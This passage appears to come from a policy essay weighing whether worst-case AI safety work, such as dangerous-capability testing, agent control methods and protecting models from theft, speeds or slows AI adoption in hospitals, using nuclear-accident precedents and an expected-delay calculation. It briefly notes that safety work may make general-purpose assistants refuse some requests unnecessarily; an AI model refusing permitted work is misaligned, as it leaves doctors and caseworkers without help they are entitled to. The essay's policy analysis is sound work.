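Worst-case safety work mostly avoids duplication, because an AI company tests a model for dangerous abilities once and every hospital that uses the model can rely on the result without filling in a form. But the work prevents few of the errors that doctors and caseworkers encounter, and some of it guards against dangers that ordinary hospital tools don't pose. It makes almost no difference to the adoption of X-ray software, though it may cause an assistant built on a general-purpose model to refuse some requests unnecessarily.

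Worst-case safety work and adoption require some of the same skills, as the AI Security Institute's work on GOV.UK Chat showed. Methods for controlling AI agents could also become useful to hospitals and public agencies as they give agents more to do.

Another argument is that worst-case safety protects hospitals from the reaction to a catastrophe elsewhere. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the best guide is other technologies. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down even its undamaged reactors, and Germany decided to close its own, but hospitals in both countries kept using X-rays and radiotherapy. After an AI catastrophe, governments might restrict the most capable models and leave specialised medical software alone. Assistants built on the most capable models would be much more exposed to such restrictions. A model can also be withdrawn without a catastrophe, as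 Fable 5 was for 19 days.

Even if a catastrophe would provoke a severe reaction, that alone is not a strong argument that safety measures speed adoption. Suppose a catastrophe would stop hospitals from adopting new AI for two years, and a safety measure makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely. On average, the measure avoids 1% of two years of delay, or about a week. If the reaction lasted ten years, it would avoid about five weeks. A measure that delayed hospital tools by six months would slow adoption on balance in either case, though it could still be worthwhile for the lives it might save by preventing the catastrophe. Protecting a model from theft delays hospital tools very little, so it could speed adoption slightly.
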